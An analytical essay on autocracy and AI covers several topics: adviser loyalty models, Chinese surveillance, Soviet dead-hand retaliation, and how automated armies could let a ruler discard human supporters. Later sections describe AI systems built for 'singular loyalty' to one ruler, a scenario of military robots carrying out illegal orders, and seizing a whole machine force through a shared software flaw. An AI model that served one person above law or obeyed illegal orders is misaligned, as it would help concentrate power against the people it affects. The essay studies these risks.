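A ruler with sound information might still choose advisers who will not use it well. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin 2026) explains this with a model in which a ruler is sometimes vulnerable but does not know when. If he chooses a risky policy while vulnerable, he loses power. A safe policy protects him but requires him to give something up. He appoints an adviser to warn him of danger, but the adviser may secretly hope for a reward from the opposition. An adviser who sees danger can lie and let the ruler choose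 the risky policy.

The adviser will lie if his reward from the opposition would be larger than

*w* + (*w* + *π*) × (1 − *q*)(1 − *θ*) / (*qθ*),

where *w* is his wage for honest service, *π* is his punishment if he lies and the ruler survives, *q* is the chance that the ruler is vulnerable, and *θ* is the chance that the adviser reads the situation correctly.

Suppose *w* is 1, *π* is 2 and *q* is 0.3. When a good adviser, who is right 90 per cent of the time, sees danger, he is 79 per cent sure that the ruler is vulnerable. He will lie for any reward above about 1.8. A poor adviser, who is right 60 per cent of the time, is only 39 per cent sure. He is more loyal because he thinks the ruler is more likely to survive and punish him, so he will lie only for a reward above about 5.7.

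How much loyalty the ruler wants depends on what will happen to him if he falls. A ruler who has killed his opponents can expect the next ruler to kill him, so he cares more about avoiding betrayal and less about good policy. He picks worse advisers, makes worse decisions, and has more reason to be afraid. Egorov and Sonin call the result a degenerate autocracy. They cite Vladimir Putin's appointment of as many as seven former bodyguards to high office, and his disregard for experts who did not support invading Ukraine in 2022. They chose these cases as illustrations, and a decision is easier to call an obvious mistake once it has failed. But they also cite research that finds autocrats pursue worse policies towards the end of their time in office.

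AI monitoring could help a ruler escape this trap if it made lying riskier. Raising the punishment in the example from 2 to 10 raises the good adviser's price from 1.8 to about 3.9, so the ruler could risk employing him. But threats of later punishment have no effect on an adviser who is certain the ruler will fall, since nobody will be left to carry them out. In that case, the system would have to expose the lie before the ruler acted on it.

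The ruler could also ask an AI system for advice instead of a person. It might be competent and have nothing to gain from the opposition. But Egorov and Sonin point out that a ruler who relies on information only someone else has is, in effect, sharing power with that person. With an AI system, that would be whoever controlled what it read and how it reported, and the ruler could doubt their loyalty as he would a human adviser's.

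### From buying support to making arrests

Xu's study provides evidence of what a government does once it has better information. A government that cannot tell determined opponents from moderate ones can try to keep the moderates content with public services open to everyone. If it can identify the determined opponents, arresting them is cheaper than providing those services. Xu therefore expected surveillance to increase arrests and reduce spending on public services.

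To test this, Xu used the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police system that reached different places at different times. Its first phase, which some areas had completed by 2005, connected population databases with identity checks at hotels, stations and internet cafés. If a petitioner on the police watch list booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted local officers, who could stop him. Xu compared changes in places that had the system with changes in places that did not, across roughly 3,000 counties and city districts.

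Counties with the completed system spent 3.6 to 11.6 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have, depending on the statistical method. Their spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly than elsewhere. A later phase added street cameras. Each county that tried them detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, when the average was 0.13.

More arrests do not prove that the police arrested the right people, because false alarms would also raise the number. Xu replies that most prisoners arrested for online activity had used the internet to organise against the regime. By 2017, the number of arrests in counties with cameras had fallen back to a level similar to that in other counties. Xu could not tell whether the police had run out of opponents to arrest or whether, as Eddie Yang's argument implies, the opponents had learned to hide.

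The study concerns citizens, not elites. A ruler who arrests a general may lose the general's troops, a risk that a county government doesn't face when it arrests an activist. But both save money if they can identify the people who threaten them instead of paying everyone who might. Xu notes that rulers face the same commitment problem with opponents they try to buy off. Monitoring that prevented generals from conspiring would make the problem worse by permanently removing the threat they pose.

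### The ally who can no longer conspire

Monitoring can at first make a ruler more generous with power. In McMahon and Slantchev's example, a general with a strength of 4 who faces a weak outside threat gets 0.32 from loyalty and 0.44 from a coup, so the ruler has to make do with a weaker general. Suppose that monitoring gives the ruler a chance *m* of stopping a coup before it starts. The general has a 64 per cent chance of winning an undetected coup and then surviving the outside threat, and he pays a cost of 0.2 in any case. A coup is now worth

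0.64(1 − *m*) − 0.2.

If *m* is at least 19 per cent, this is no more than the 0.32 he gets by staying loyal. Even rather poor monitoring would therefore let the ruler keep the stronger general, who is more likely to defeat an invasion.

The general gets 0.32 because, in the example, a loyal general who survives receives a reward of 0.4. The ruler has no reason to keep the reward at that level if he can stop more coups.

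| Chance that monitoring stops a coup | Smallest reward that keeps the general from a coup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.55 |
| 25% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.15 |
| 75% | 0 |

At 25 per cent, both men can gain, since the general keeps his command and the ruler has little to fear from him. At 75 per cent, the ruler no longer has to pay the general to prevent a coup. He may still need to pay him to fight invaders, but the general can no longer use the threat of a coup to stop the ruler from cheating him.

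A ruler might promise to use the system only against traitors and to leave honest supporters free to defend their rights. That distinction would be very hard for software to make. When the captains in Myerson's strong court agree to bring down a ruler who has cheated one of them, they meet privately, count their troops and settle on a day. Ambitious captains who want the throne would do the same. A system good enough to prevent them from meeting would also prevent captains from meeting to defend their rights.

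The ruler would then be close to Myerson's absolute ruler, who could not recruit anyone against a strong rival. A ruler who still has wars to win therefore has a reason to leave some places unmonitored, so that his supporters can believe his promises. Once he feels secure, he no longer has that reason and can start monitoring those places too.

The ruler's supporters should therefore object before he installs the system, while they can still meet and plan. Zero Trust's designers seem to have expected such objections, since they kept it away from the most powerful officials. But a general who objects looks as if he has something to hide, and each general may hope that the ruler will use the system only against his rivals.

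A ruler with extensive surveillance may still need men who are willing to use force for him. After the protests of 2022, Iran installed AI-driven street cameras to catch women who broke the dress code. In January 2026, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions of people nevertheless joined protests in all 31 provinces. The regime survived because its forces and foreign militias used live ammunition, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Cameras could help a ruler stop his commanders from plotting together, but they could not replace the commanders and their men if they refused to shoot.

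## What do automatic retaliation systems show about commitment by machine?

A ruler cannot be sure that his soldiers will shoot, and his supporters cannot be sure of one another. They may swear to bring down the regime if he cheats any of them, but they would lose their posts, and perhaps their lives, by doing so. Nuclear planners faced the same difficulty on a larger scale during the Cold War, and some considered leaving the decision to retaliate to a machine. This led to the dead-hand system, which retaliates automatically, or nearly so, after an attack has killed its owner or cut off his communications.

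### A threat nobody would want to carry out

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed retaliatory threats in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A government may threaten to destroy an enemy's cities if the enemy attacks. Once the enemy has attacked, carrying out the threat would not bring back the dead and might provoke a further attack. An enemy who expects the survivors to see this may not believe the threat. Schelling argued that the government can gain by giving up its freedom to back down, as long as the enemy knows it has done so. For example, it can hand the decision to someone with fixed orders or to a mechanism.

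The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) describes a 1972 Soviet exercise in which the country's leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens. Leonid Brezhnev then had to push a button. A general who was there remembered that Brezhnev "trembled" and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise, a hesitation that a machine would not show.

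Schelling also observed that a promise burdens the person who makes it when it works, whereas a threat does so when it fails. A ruler who keeps his word to a general pays him every year, but a threat that deters the ruler from cheating never has to be carried out. An automatic threat against the ruler could therefore back his promise with little added burden, provided it was never carried out by mistake.

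### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme case of automatic retaliation in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined that for 10 billion dollars the United States could build a device able to kill everyone on Earth, in a passage reprinted in *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). The device would sit thousands of feet underground, and a computer linked to hundreds of sensors would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, so a Soviet leader who ordered such an attack would also kill himself and his own people.

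Kahn's "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine" would punish lesser offences too. Its computer would monitor world affairs, and the United States would publish a code of everything the Soviet Union must not do. Any violation would end the world. This machine is closer to an AI enforcer than the original because it would have to interpret political events instead of counting explosions. Kahn expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine and publish their own code. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, since each would probably begin by forbidding the other side to build such a machine.

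Kahn opposed building these devices. According to the Hudson Institute, a think tank he helped to found, he thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The doomsday machine is not controllable. Even if it deterred well, a single failure would kill too many people too automatically, and nobody could intervene. Replacing the computer with human decision-makers would not have satisfied Kahn, because he doubted that any government would pay billions to give a few individuals the power to end the world.

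He also had political objections. Many people would regard building the machine as the worst provocation short of an attack, and leaders disliked a weapon aimed at their own population. He thought most leaders would rather surrender or accept a large risk of surprise attack. Apart from morality and politics, his main reason for not building it was that both superpowers had too much to lose. A dictator who expects his successor to kill him has less to lose, so this reason is less reassuring in his case.

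### What the Soviet Union built

The Soviet system was called Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) describes how it worked, drawing mainly on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who helped build it.

Perimeter stayed mostly dormant until a high official switched it on in a crisis. It then used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it found signs of one, it checked whether its lines to the General Staff, the military high command, still worked. If they did, and no more signs of attack came for between 15 minutes and an hour, it shut itself down on the assumption that someone with authority was still alive. If the lines were dead, it passed the power to launch to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker, who might be a minister or a 25-year-old junior officer.

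If the people in the bunker decided to launch, command rockets would take off and radio the order to the surviving missiles. The Soviets tested this relay on 13 November 1984. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reports that a radio station near Moscow sent the order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed it in flight to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then launched towards the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both missiles, but the launches looked like an ordinary test. According to Thompson, Perimeter entered service in 1985.

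Accounts differ on how much of the decision to launch was automated. Blair, a former American missile officer, interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system. He wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automatic. Yarynich insisted that the officers *can* launch but do not have to. He added that before 1985 the high command had rejected several designs that needed no human.

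*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995), a collection of interviews made for the Pentagon, offers some support for Yarynich. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, said in 1993 that he and his staff had designed an automatic trigger and that two senior officials had approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and it "was never realized". In 1992, however, Korobushin had described a system that would launch every missile automatically once someone switched it on.

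The command rockets and the 1984 test are therefore fairly well established. A human in the bunker probably had to make the launch decision, but this is less certain because the evidence is mostly the memories of a few retired officials. The popular story of a machine that would start a nuclear war by itself whenever it lost contact with Moscow probably describes a design that the Soviets considered and rejected. Requiring a human decision might have made little difference in practice. Thompson suggested to Yarynich that a soldier alone in a bunker, with a checklist and every sign that his country had been destroyed, would launch. Yarynich replied that he could not say what he would do himself.

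### A deterrent that nobody had heard of

A machine cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. George Shultz, the US secretary of state for most of the 1980s, told Thompson he had never heard of Perimeter, and the Soviet military had not even told its own arms negotiators. The Americans, by contrast, made sure the Soviets knew about their nearest equivalent. From 1961 to 1990, they always had a command aircraft in the air that could order retaliation if the commanders on the ground were dead.

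One reason for the secrecy was fear that the Americans would find a way to disable the system. Yarynich and another former official, Alexander Zheleznyakov, told Thompson another reason, that Perimeter existed to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. After American Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany in late 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first explosion. That September, a Soviet satellite system had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches and reported five incoming missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had waited for more evidence. A leader who received such a warning could switch Perimeter on and wait too, since nothing would happen after a false alarm and somebody would still retaliate after a real attack.

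Only the Soviet leadership had to know about Perimeter for it to work as a restraint at home, so secrecy undermined it only as a threat to the Americans. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wanted the United States to have the same freedom to wait, and called for forces that could survive an attack and so "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory".

Waiting would be just as valuable to a general who hears that the ruler may be about to purge him. In the earlier AI monitoring example, only 16 per cent of such warnings were true, but a general who ignored one might lose his troops before he could use them. If he trusted a device to punish the ruler after a real purge, he could wait instead of acting on a doubtful warning.

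Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, has since become public knowledge. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed that it was still working. In the summer of 2025, the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev referred to it in a public quarrel with Donald Trump. On 1 August, Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions. The exchange fits Kahn's view that such machines are provocative, though it revealed nothing new about the system.

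The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, according to the White House, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need for human control over such decisions. Neither statement came with a way to check compliance. Perimeter as Yarynich describes it would arguably satisfy both, since an officer makes the final decision.

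### The ruler's device and the supporters' device

Inside a regime, either the ruler or his supporters could own a dead-hand device, with opposite effects on his promises.

A ruler might set up a program that holds the only keys to the state's foreign accounts and destroys them if he fails to enter a code each day. Suppose a general expects a net gain of 25 from a coup. Without the program, the ruler has to leave him at least 25 to prevent one. With it, the general would take over a bankrupt country and, after the costs of the coup, end up worse off than if he had not attempted it. The ruler can now pay him nothing. The program makes the ruler safer but his promises to the general less credible, because it does not react when he dismisses the general or takes his money, and it removes the threat of a coup that used to deter him from doing so.

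Such a device would also threaten people who never planned a coup, because it would go off even if the ruler stopped entering the code because he had died in his sleep. Plotters who knew about the program might capture the ruler alive and force him to keep entering the code. To deter them, he would have to keep them unsure whether a second, secret code would set off the program.

The supporters' device would instead react to a broken promise by the ruler. If he dismissed the general in breach of their agreement, it would take something from him, such as money he had placed beyond his reach. A ruler who kept his word would lose nothing unless the device made a mistake. Only this kind of device backs the ruler's promises, because only this kind makes the penalty depend on his own conduct.

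A ruler's device and his supporters' device could conflict in the way Kahn foresaw. The ruler could program his to go off if his supporters installed one, and they could treat his installing one as a breach. Whichever side finished its device first would have the advantage, which is another reason for supporters to settle the matter while the ruler still needs them.

### The price of a false alarm

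If the ruler gains 20 by cheating and the device detects cheating 90 per cent of the time, a penalty *L* deters him when 0.9 × *L* is at least 20, so a penalty of just over 22 is enough. But supporters who are angry or afraid may want a device that would destroy the whole regime, which is worth 400 to the ruler.

Suppose either device has a 1 per cent chance each year of going off by mistake. The chance of no mistakes in 20 years is 0.99^20, or 82 per cent, so the chance of at least one is 18 per cent. The table assumes that the parties can reset the smaller device after a mistake, and it ignores interest.

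| | Penalty of about 22 | Destruction of a regime worth 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate needed to deter a gain of 20 | 90% | 5% |
| Average cost of mistakes to an honest ruler, per year | 0.22 | 4 |
| Average cost of mistakes over 20 years | 4.4 | 73 |

If being believed is worth 3 a year to the ruler, he will accept the smaller device and refuse the larger one. His supporters should also refuse the larger one, since they would lose their positions when the regime fell. Its only advantage is that it deters even when it misses 19 breaches out of 20. To do no more harm on average than the smaller device, it would have to go off by mistake only about once in 1,800 years, and no test could run long enough to show that it did.

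Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that chance can reduce a threat that is too large. If each alarm had only a one-in-18 chance of setting off the larger device, the device would deter the ruler as well as a penalty of 22 does, with the same average loss to an honest ruler. The risk that a mistake would destroy the regime within 20 years would fall to about 1 per cent. A graduated penalty, such as an escrow account allows, is still better if the parties can arrange one, because the damage it does can be repaired.

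Perimeter's designers guarded against false alarms by requiring an order to switch on, an explosion and a dead communications line together. The supporters could likewise require two monitors to agree. If each detects 90 per cent of breaches and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of years, and their errors are independent, together they detect 81 per cent of breaches. The penalty then has to rise from about 22 to about 25, but the chance of a mistaken penalty within 20 years falls from 18 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The added safety is well worth the larger penalty, though much of it is lost if one event, such as a power failure during a riot, can mislead both monitors.

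### Who may call it off?

An automatic retaliation system needs some way to be stopped, because otherwise a false alarm leads to disaster, but it does not bind a ruler who can stop it himself. As a compromise, Perimeter's designers made the system shut down if it could still reach the Soviet General Staff, so the side it protected could stop it but the enemy it was meant to punish could not.

Applied to the ruler and the general, this would give the general the right to cancel the penalty. Whether he would use that right honestly depends on where the penalty goes.

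If the device would destroy the regime, the general would also lose whatever he has left. So he would cancel the penalty even after a real breach, and the ruler, knowing this, would cheat him anyway. The doomsday version brings back the problem that automation was supposed to solve.

If the device destroyed 22 of the ruler's money, the general would neither gain nor lose. He could then be honest about a false alarm. But after a real breach, the ruler could offer him 5 to cancel the penalty, and both would be better off if he accepted.

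If the device paid the 22 to the general, the ruler would have to offer him at least as much to cancel, so the ruler would lose at least 22 either way. But the general would also want to keep the money after a false alarm, so the right to cancel should go to the other factions, acting together. They have no claim on the money, and they need the device to work because the ruler might cheat one of them next. The ruler could still try to bribe them, but he would have to win over several factions.

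The factions would need time to investigate an alarm, so the device could freeze the 22 at once and pay it after thirty days unless they objected. This delay does little harm when the money is already out of the ruler's reach, but it is dangerous if the penalty depends on troops or weapons, because he could use the thirty days to seize them.

Unlike the Americans with Perimeter, the ruler must know in advance what counts as a breach and what the penalty will be. He also needs proof that the device works, which is a large problem in itself. The supporters can keep the locations of keys and backup machines secret without weakening the threat.

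They should also keep checking the device after they install it. In 1962, according to Thompson, US defence secretary Robert McNamara ordered combination locks for every American nuclear weapon, to stop a rogue officer from launching one. Strategic Air Command found the locks a nuisance and set every code to all zeros. The Defense Department did not find out until 1977.

### When many people can make such pledges

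Only two countries had the sensors, rockets and bunkers for nuclear retaliation on this scale. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests that advanced AI could let many more people and groups make binding pledges. Two countries could agree to restrict their automated armies in a way that each could verify, or have "treaty bots" enforce an agreement. A person or a country could also make an irrevocable pledge alone, for example to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction even if doing so would hurt whoever made the pledge.

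MacAskill treats this as a possibility and does not explain how to build it. Simple pledges would be the easiest to prove to others. A program that destroys a deposit when a payment doesn't arrive needs no judgement, and anyone can read it. Kahn's machine for punishing political offences would need much more judgement, as would a device that protects a general from every way a ruler might cheat him.

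MacAskill also warns that two parties could set up an agreement that lasts indefinitely, even if both come to regret it. For instance, an agreement between a ruler and a general might require them to keep an army the country can no longer afford. Supporters who want to avoid this could give their device an end date, but the ruler would have less and less reason to keep his word as that date approached.

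MacAskill expects tools for blackmail to favour reckless groups, because a group that values many lives, including its own members', cannot credibly threaten to destroy them. Automation might let more careful people make such threats credibly too, but they would first have to be willing to build the device. In a dictatorship, the person most willing to build one may be a ruler who does not care what happens to the country after he falls.

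The risk of error would also grow with the number of devices and the years they ran. If a ruler and nine factions each owned a device with a 1 per cent yearly chance of going off by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one within 20 years would be 87 per cent. With penalties of 22, the others could compensate the victim and carry on. But if each device were set to go off when another attacked, one false alarm could set off all ten.

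## What is left of the bargain when AI can do the supporters' work?

A general with his own troops has power over a ruler because he can take them to someone else. The ruler pays him not to. If machines could fight, police and administer for the ruler, losing the general's support would no longer endanger the ruler. The general would become a dispensable supporter, and the payments could stop.

The bargain can fail before machines are able to do the supporters' work, if the supporters expect that they will. Suppose a ruler promises a general a share of the oil revenue for twenty years, and the general expects machines to replace his troops in five. He will value the promise at five years of payments at most, and may decide that this is too little to risk his life for.

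People have worried for at least ten years that AI could make rulers less dependent on their supporters. Roff (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression*, urged people debating autonomous weapons to consider their use at home as well as in wars between states. One reader replied that less advanced versions of these weapons could also reduce the number of loyal troops a regime needs to survive.

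### From dispensable citizens to dispensable elites

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about humanity as a whole. It argues that governments and economies serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI takes over their work, the state has less reason to do so, even if nobody intends any harm and people can still vote.

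Dictators face this pressure too, since even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. Kulveit and colleagues write that those people can restrain a government by overthrowing it, or standing aside while others do, and by refusing particular orders. AI would weaken both restraints. If a government can control its AI systems, they won't build their own power bases or challenge it out of conviction, as officials sometimes do.

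Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with states funded by oil. Such a state needs little tax from its citizens, so it can ignore them. But its rulers still need people to fight and govern, so they spend much of the oil money on keeping the army and the leading families loyal. Elites have therefore often gained when citizens became less important. They would be wrong to expect the same from AI, because a machine force (military, police or administrative capacity that obeys the ruler and needs no willing human supporters) would replace their services too.

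*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) mentions the samurai as an armed elite that lost its place in this way. After Japan's Meiji restoration of 1868, the samurai, who had trained all their lives with the sword, were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles and artillery. The government ended their stipends, and when samurai in the south-west rebelled in 1877, the conscript army defeated them within the year. But men still had to fire the new weapons, so Japan's rulers had exchanged one group of armed supporters for another. With a fully automated army, no group would take the samurai's place.

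MacAskill expects that a leader with loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would need far fewer supporters, but still some. He adds that such a leader could keep the same values for much longer, since fewer people could force a change of course.

### Machines built to obey one man

An AI system has a singular loyalty if its makers openly build it to obey one person or office above law and institutions. Forethought contrasts such systems with human staff, whose allegiance a leader has to earn and keep. A colonel may have a conscience, a family and hopes of serving the next government, and the ruler has to consider all of these before giving him any order that might shock him.

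In a democracy, Forethought expects strong pressure to make military and government AI follow the law, but it sees several ways a leader could still get what he wants. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can argue that their machines should obey him. It is hard to specify what a machine should do when a president and a court disagree about what is legal. In a war, an army may buy systems before anyone has settled such questions. In one of Forethought's scenarios, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.

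A dictator would hardly need these excuses. He appoints the judges and the procurement officers, so he could order machines built to obey him. Only his supporters could object, and some of them might hope to share control of the machines.

That hope is probably mistaken. Forethought warns that someone who seizes power with human help could afterwards replace all his helpers with AI, including his closest allies. A general who helps to install machines loyal only to the ruler is making it easier for the ruler to replace him, whatever the ruler has promised.

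Foreign governments might have a reason to stop a ruler from replacing his commanders with AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military competition will push people out of command, because AI will be faster and may be cheaper, and refusing to use it may look irresponsible. The paper suggests that each country might benefit from insisting that its adversaries keep humans in control. It also raises the question of whether AI that controls dangerous weapons can leave room for human disobedience. A ruler's own commanders share his foreign enemies' interest in keeping humans in control, since their power over him comes largely from their ability to disobey.

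### Machines on Myerson's island

This calculation extends Myerson's numerical island example to estimate how large a machine force would have to be before a ruler chose to cheat his captains. It does not come from his paper. As before, the revenue is 90 a year, the ruler has promised 30 captains 2.5 each, and every rival brings 30 captains. The ruler now also has a machine force of size *a* that costs him nothing. Each unit always obeys and fights as well as one captain with his troops.

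If the ruler keeps his promise, he has 15 a year left for himself, and the captains and machines fight side by side. His position is worth

15 / (0.25 − 0.2*p*),

where *p* = *p*(30 + *a*|30) is his chance of winning each battle. If he cheats the captains, their strong court brings on a challenge at once, and he has to survive it with the machines alone. If he does survive, he keeps the whole revenue until a later challenger beats him. Cheating is therefore worth

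*q* × 90 / (0.25 − 0.2*q*),

where *q* = *p*(*a*|30) is the machines' chance of winning by themselves.

Without machines, keeping the promise is worth 100 to the ruler and cheating is worth nothing. With 10 units of machines, keeping it is worth 117 and cheating 67, so he still pays. With 20 units, the values are 132 and 177, so he cheats. He switches at about 15.6 units, roughly half the size of a rival's force.

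At that point the machines would lose the first battle 73 per cent of the time. The ruler takes the risk because his position after a victory would be worth about 460. In the formula, a defeated ruler loses only his income. A ruler who expected his enemies to kill him if he lost would want better odds, and might wait for a larger machine force, though he would not need one strong enough to make victory certain.

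The result also depends on what the captains and the rivals do.

| Assumption | Machine force above which cheating pays |
|---|---|
| The cheated captains stand aside | About 15.6 |
| They stand aside, but every rival has as many machines as the ruler | About 24 |
| The cheated captains join the first challenger | About 28.5 |
| The captains avoid being cheated by accepting the lowest wage for which they would fight | About 44 |

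If rivals also have machines, the ruler's machines give him less of an advantage, so he needs his captains for longer. But once both sides have about 24 units, he will risk fighting without his captains.

The captains protect themselves better by changing sides. If they join the first challenger, the ruler's machines have to beat 60 captains instead of 30, so he does not dare to cheat until he has nearly twice as many. The general should therefore worry about anything that stops him from leaving with his troops, such as vehicles that start only with the ruler's permission.

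In the last row, the captains stay with the ruler and give up part of their pay. Machines improve their side's chance of winning, so the captains will risk a battle for less. When the ruler has 44 units, a captain will fight for about 1.57. All 30 then cost 47 instead of 75, and the ruler would rather pay that than fight without them. By accepting less, the captains can keep his promise credible for much longer, but they lose more than a third of what he promised.

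### Fewer captains, each with less

A ruler with some machines may want to keep some of his captains. The next table shows how many he would choose if he could pick a new army before a battle and pay captains the lowest wage they would accept. The rivals again have 30 captains and no machines.

| Machine force | Captains he would choose | Captains' share of the revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 83% |
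| 10 | 25 | 62% |
| 20 | 19 | 44% |
| 30 | 13 | 29% |

This fits MacAskill's prediction of a smaller coalition. The supporters lose most of their income while the ruler still needs some of them, so they have reason to act long before AI can do all their work.

The ruler can turn his captains against one another. Suppose he has 30 units and owes 30 captains 2.5 each. He secretly offers 13 of them 5 each if they help him dismiss the other 17, which would cut his wage bill from 75 to 65. If the 17 rebel by themselves, he and the 13 will beat them about 80 per cent of the time. Allowing for the risk of losing, his position is worth 162, compared with 147 if he keeps his word to everyone. The 13 also gain, since the deal is worth about 21 to each of them after the cost of the battle, compared with about 15 for staying loyal to their colleagues.

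The plot fails if the 17 can join a rival who has 30 captains of his own. The ruler would then win only 47 per cent of the time, and his position would be worth 94. So a purge is safest for him when its victims have no rival nearby to join.

In Myerson's original strong court, each captain defends the others because he wants a large army beside him in the next battle. Machines weaken this motive, since they can replace the men who leave.

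### When the captains can see the machines coming

Suppose the ruler has no machines yet, but everyone knows that in five years he will have enough to replace his captains. A rival attacks today. The ruler offers his 30 captains the island's whole revenue, which comes to 3 each, and they believe he will pay until the machines arrive.

Those payments would stop after five years, or earlier if another challenger arrived. In Myerson's terms they are worth

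3 × (1 − e^(−0.25 × 5)) / 0.25,

or about 8.6. A captain has an even chance of winning and receiving them, so fighting is worth 4.3 to him and costs him 5. He stays at home. Hiring a smaller army and paying each captain more doesn't help either. When the machines are less than about six years away, the ruler cannot afford an army of any size against a rival with 30 captains.

If a rival is known to have no AI systems on order, his supporters can expect their wages to continue, so he can recruit them for less. A ruler who announces that he will soon need no supporters may therefore have no one to defend him until his AI systems arrive.

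This calculation assumes that the machines arrive all at once on a known date. If some arrive early, they raise the ruler's chance of winning, and captains may fight for him after all. If every contender has machines on order, they will all find it hard to recruit, and none will have a special advantage. The ruler can also lie about the date, but once his supporters suspect what is coming, he has to pay them more or offer them a stronger guarantee than his word.

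### Would the supporters strike first?

Replacing an army takes time, so commanders should have a chance to notice and stop it. They have faced a similar threat before, because rulers often build a second armed force to check the regular army, which political scientists call counterbalancing. *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) finds that creating a new security force raises the odds of a coup attempt in the following year, so soldiers apparently do sometimes act before the new force can replace or restrain them.

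The same study also finds that coups against counterbalanced regimes fail more often, mainly because the second force gives some soldiers a reason to resist. A machine force might help rulers even more in this respect, because its resistance would not depend on soldiers' motives.

The kind of force also matters. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin found that coup attempts become more likely in the year after a ruler creates a popular militia or an intelligence service, but found no statistically significant link between coup attempts and new presidential guards or militarized police forces. This suggests that officers react less to some new forces than to others, though new guards and militarized police may still raise the risk by an amount too small or too variable to show up in the data.

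Robots could be among the rival forces that alarm generals least. A ruler who founds a militia has to recruit men, appoint a commander and build barracks, and the generals will notice. A ruler who buys robots for a war can put them under the generals' command. The generals may ask for them, because robots save their soldiers' lives. The ruler can later change whom the robots obey through a software update that isn't publicly visible.

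Each commander may also misjudge whom the machines will replace. An army chief might welcome robots that patrol the capital because they weaken the interior minister's police, and the interior minister might welcome automated drones because they weaken the army. Neither would start a coup to protect the other, and both might realize too late that the ruler no longer needs them.

Timing would still be a serious problem for the ruler. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) asks how dictators manage to divide their armed forces despite the risk of military retaliation, and builds on research that treats timing as essential. A failed coup can give the ruler an opportunity, since rulers who survive one tend to take power from their coalition quickly afterwards. Supporters who strike too soon and lose may therefore speed up their own replacement. Supporters can also strike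 too late, as the samurai did in 1877, after the government had trained an army that could defeat them.

Gradual replacement thus gives supporters a real chance to resist, but doesn't guarantee that they will succeed. They have to recognise the threat while they are still strong, agree that it threatens all of them, and win the conflict with the ruler.

### Can a ruler rely on machines?

A ruler with an automated army would still need people to build and repair it. Palladium's *War by Other Means* predicts that machines will do more of the fighting while humans move into maintenance, refinement and training. These technicians could become a new elite with demands of their own, but this would not restore the position of old supporters such as generals, who could not punish a ruler's broken promise by withholding the technicians' work.

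In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) goes further, arguing that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. Hackers and hostile AI agents can attack from abroad, where the state's police can't reach them. A dictator controls people partly by threatening them, but he can't imprison an AI agent or frighten it into confessing. Such an agent also has no real devotion to the nation or the party, so a regime that relies on loyalty and sacrifice would have only an imitation of them.

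A ruler may not mind that a machine only imitates devotion. He demands devotion from his officers, and threatens them, because they could otherwise desert him. He does not need devotion from a machine that always follows his orders. Its lack of emotion would matter only if it made the machine less reliable.

The danger of hacking or hidden faults is harder to dismiss. A plotter in a human army has to win over its commanders one by one, and any of them may betray him, but someone who finds a flaw in the software that all the machines share could take control of the whole force at once. Human supporters are a kind of insurance against this danger because they can still fight if the machines stop.

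The island example shows roughly what this insurance is worth. Suppose every battle carries a one-in-four chance that all the machines fail. If the cheated captains stand aside, the force above which the ruler gains by cheating them rises from about 15.6 units to about 20. That is a modest increase for such an unreliable army. The ruler would be far more cautious if an enemy might turn the machines against him instead of disabling them, and Veitch's objection is strongest in that case.

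Veitch also points out that many authoritarian regimes depend on economic growth for public support, while AI may bring growth by reducing the role and worth of human labour. During the move to an automated state, a government might therefore make millions of citizens redundant and angry. It could then need its police and generals more than ever, and they might get better terms, but they would lose this advantage once machines could control the crowds.

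### What if supporters matter for more than their force?

As Myerson argues, a ruler's everyday authority rests on shared expectations. Kulveit and colleagues stress that states depend on voluntary compliance to collect taxes and keep order. Machines cannot make people believe that a government has a right to rule.

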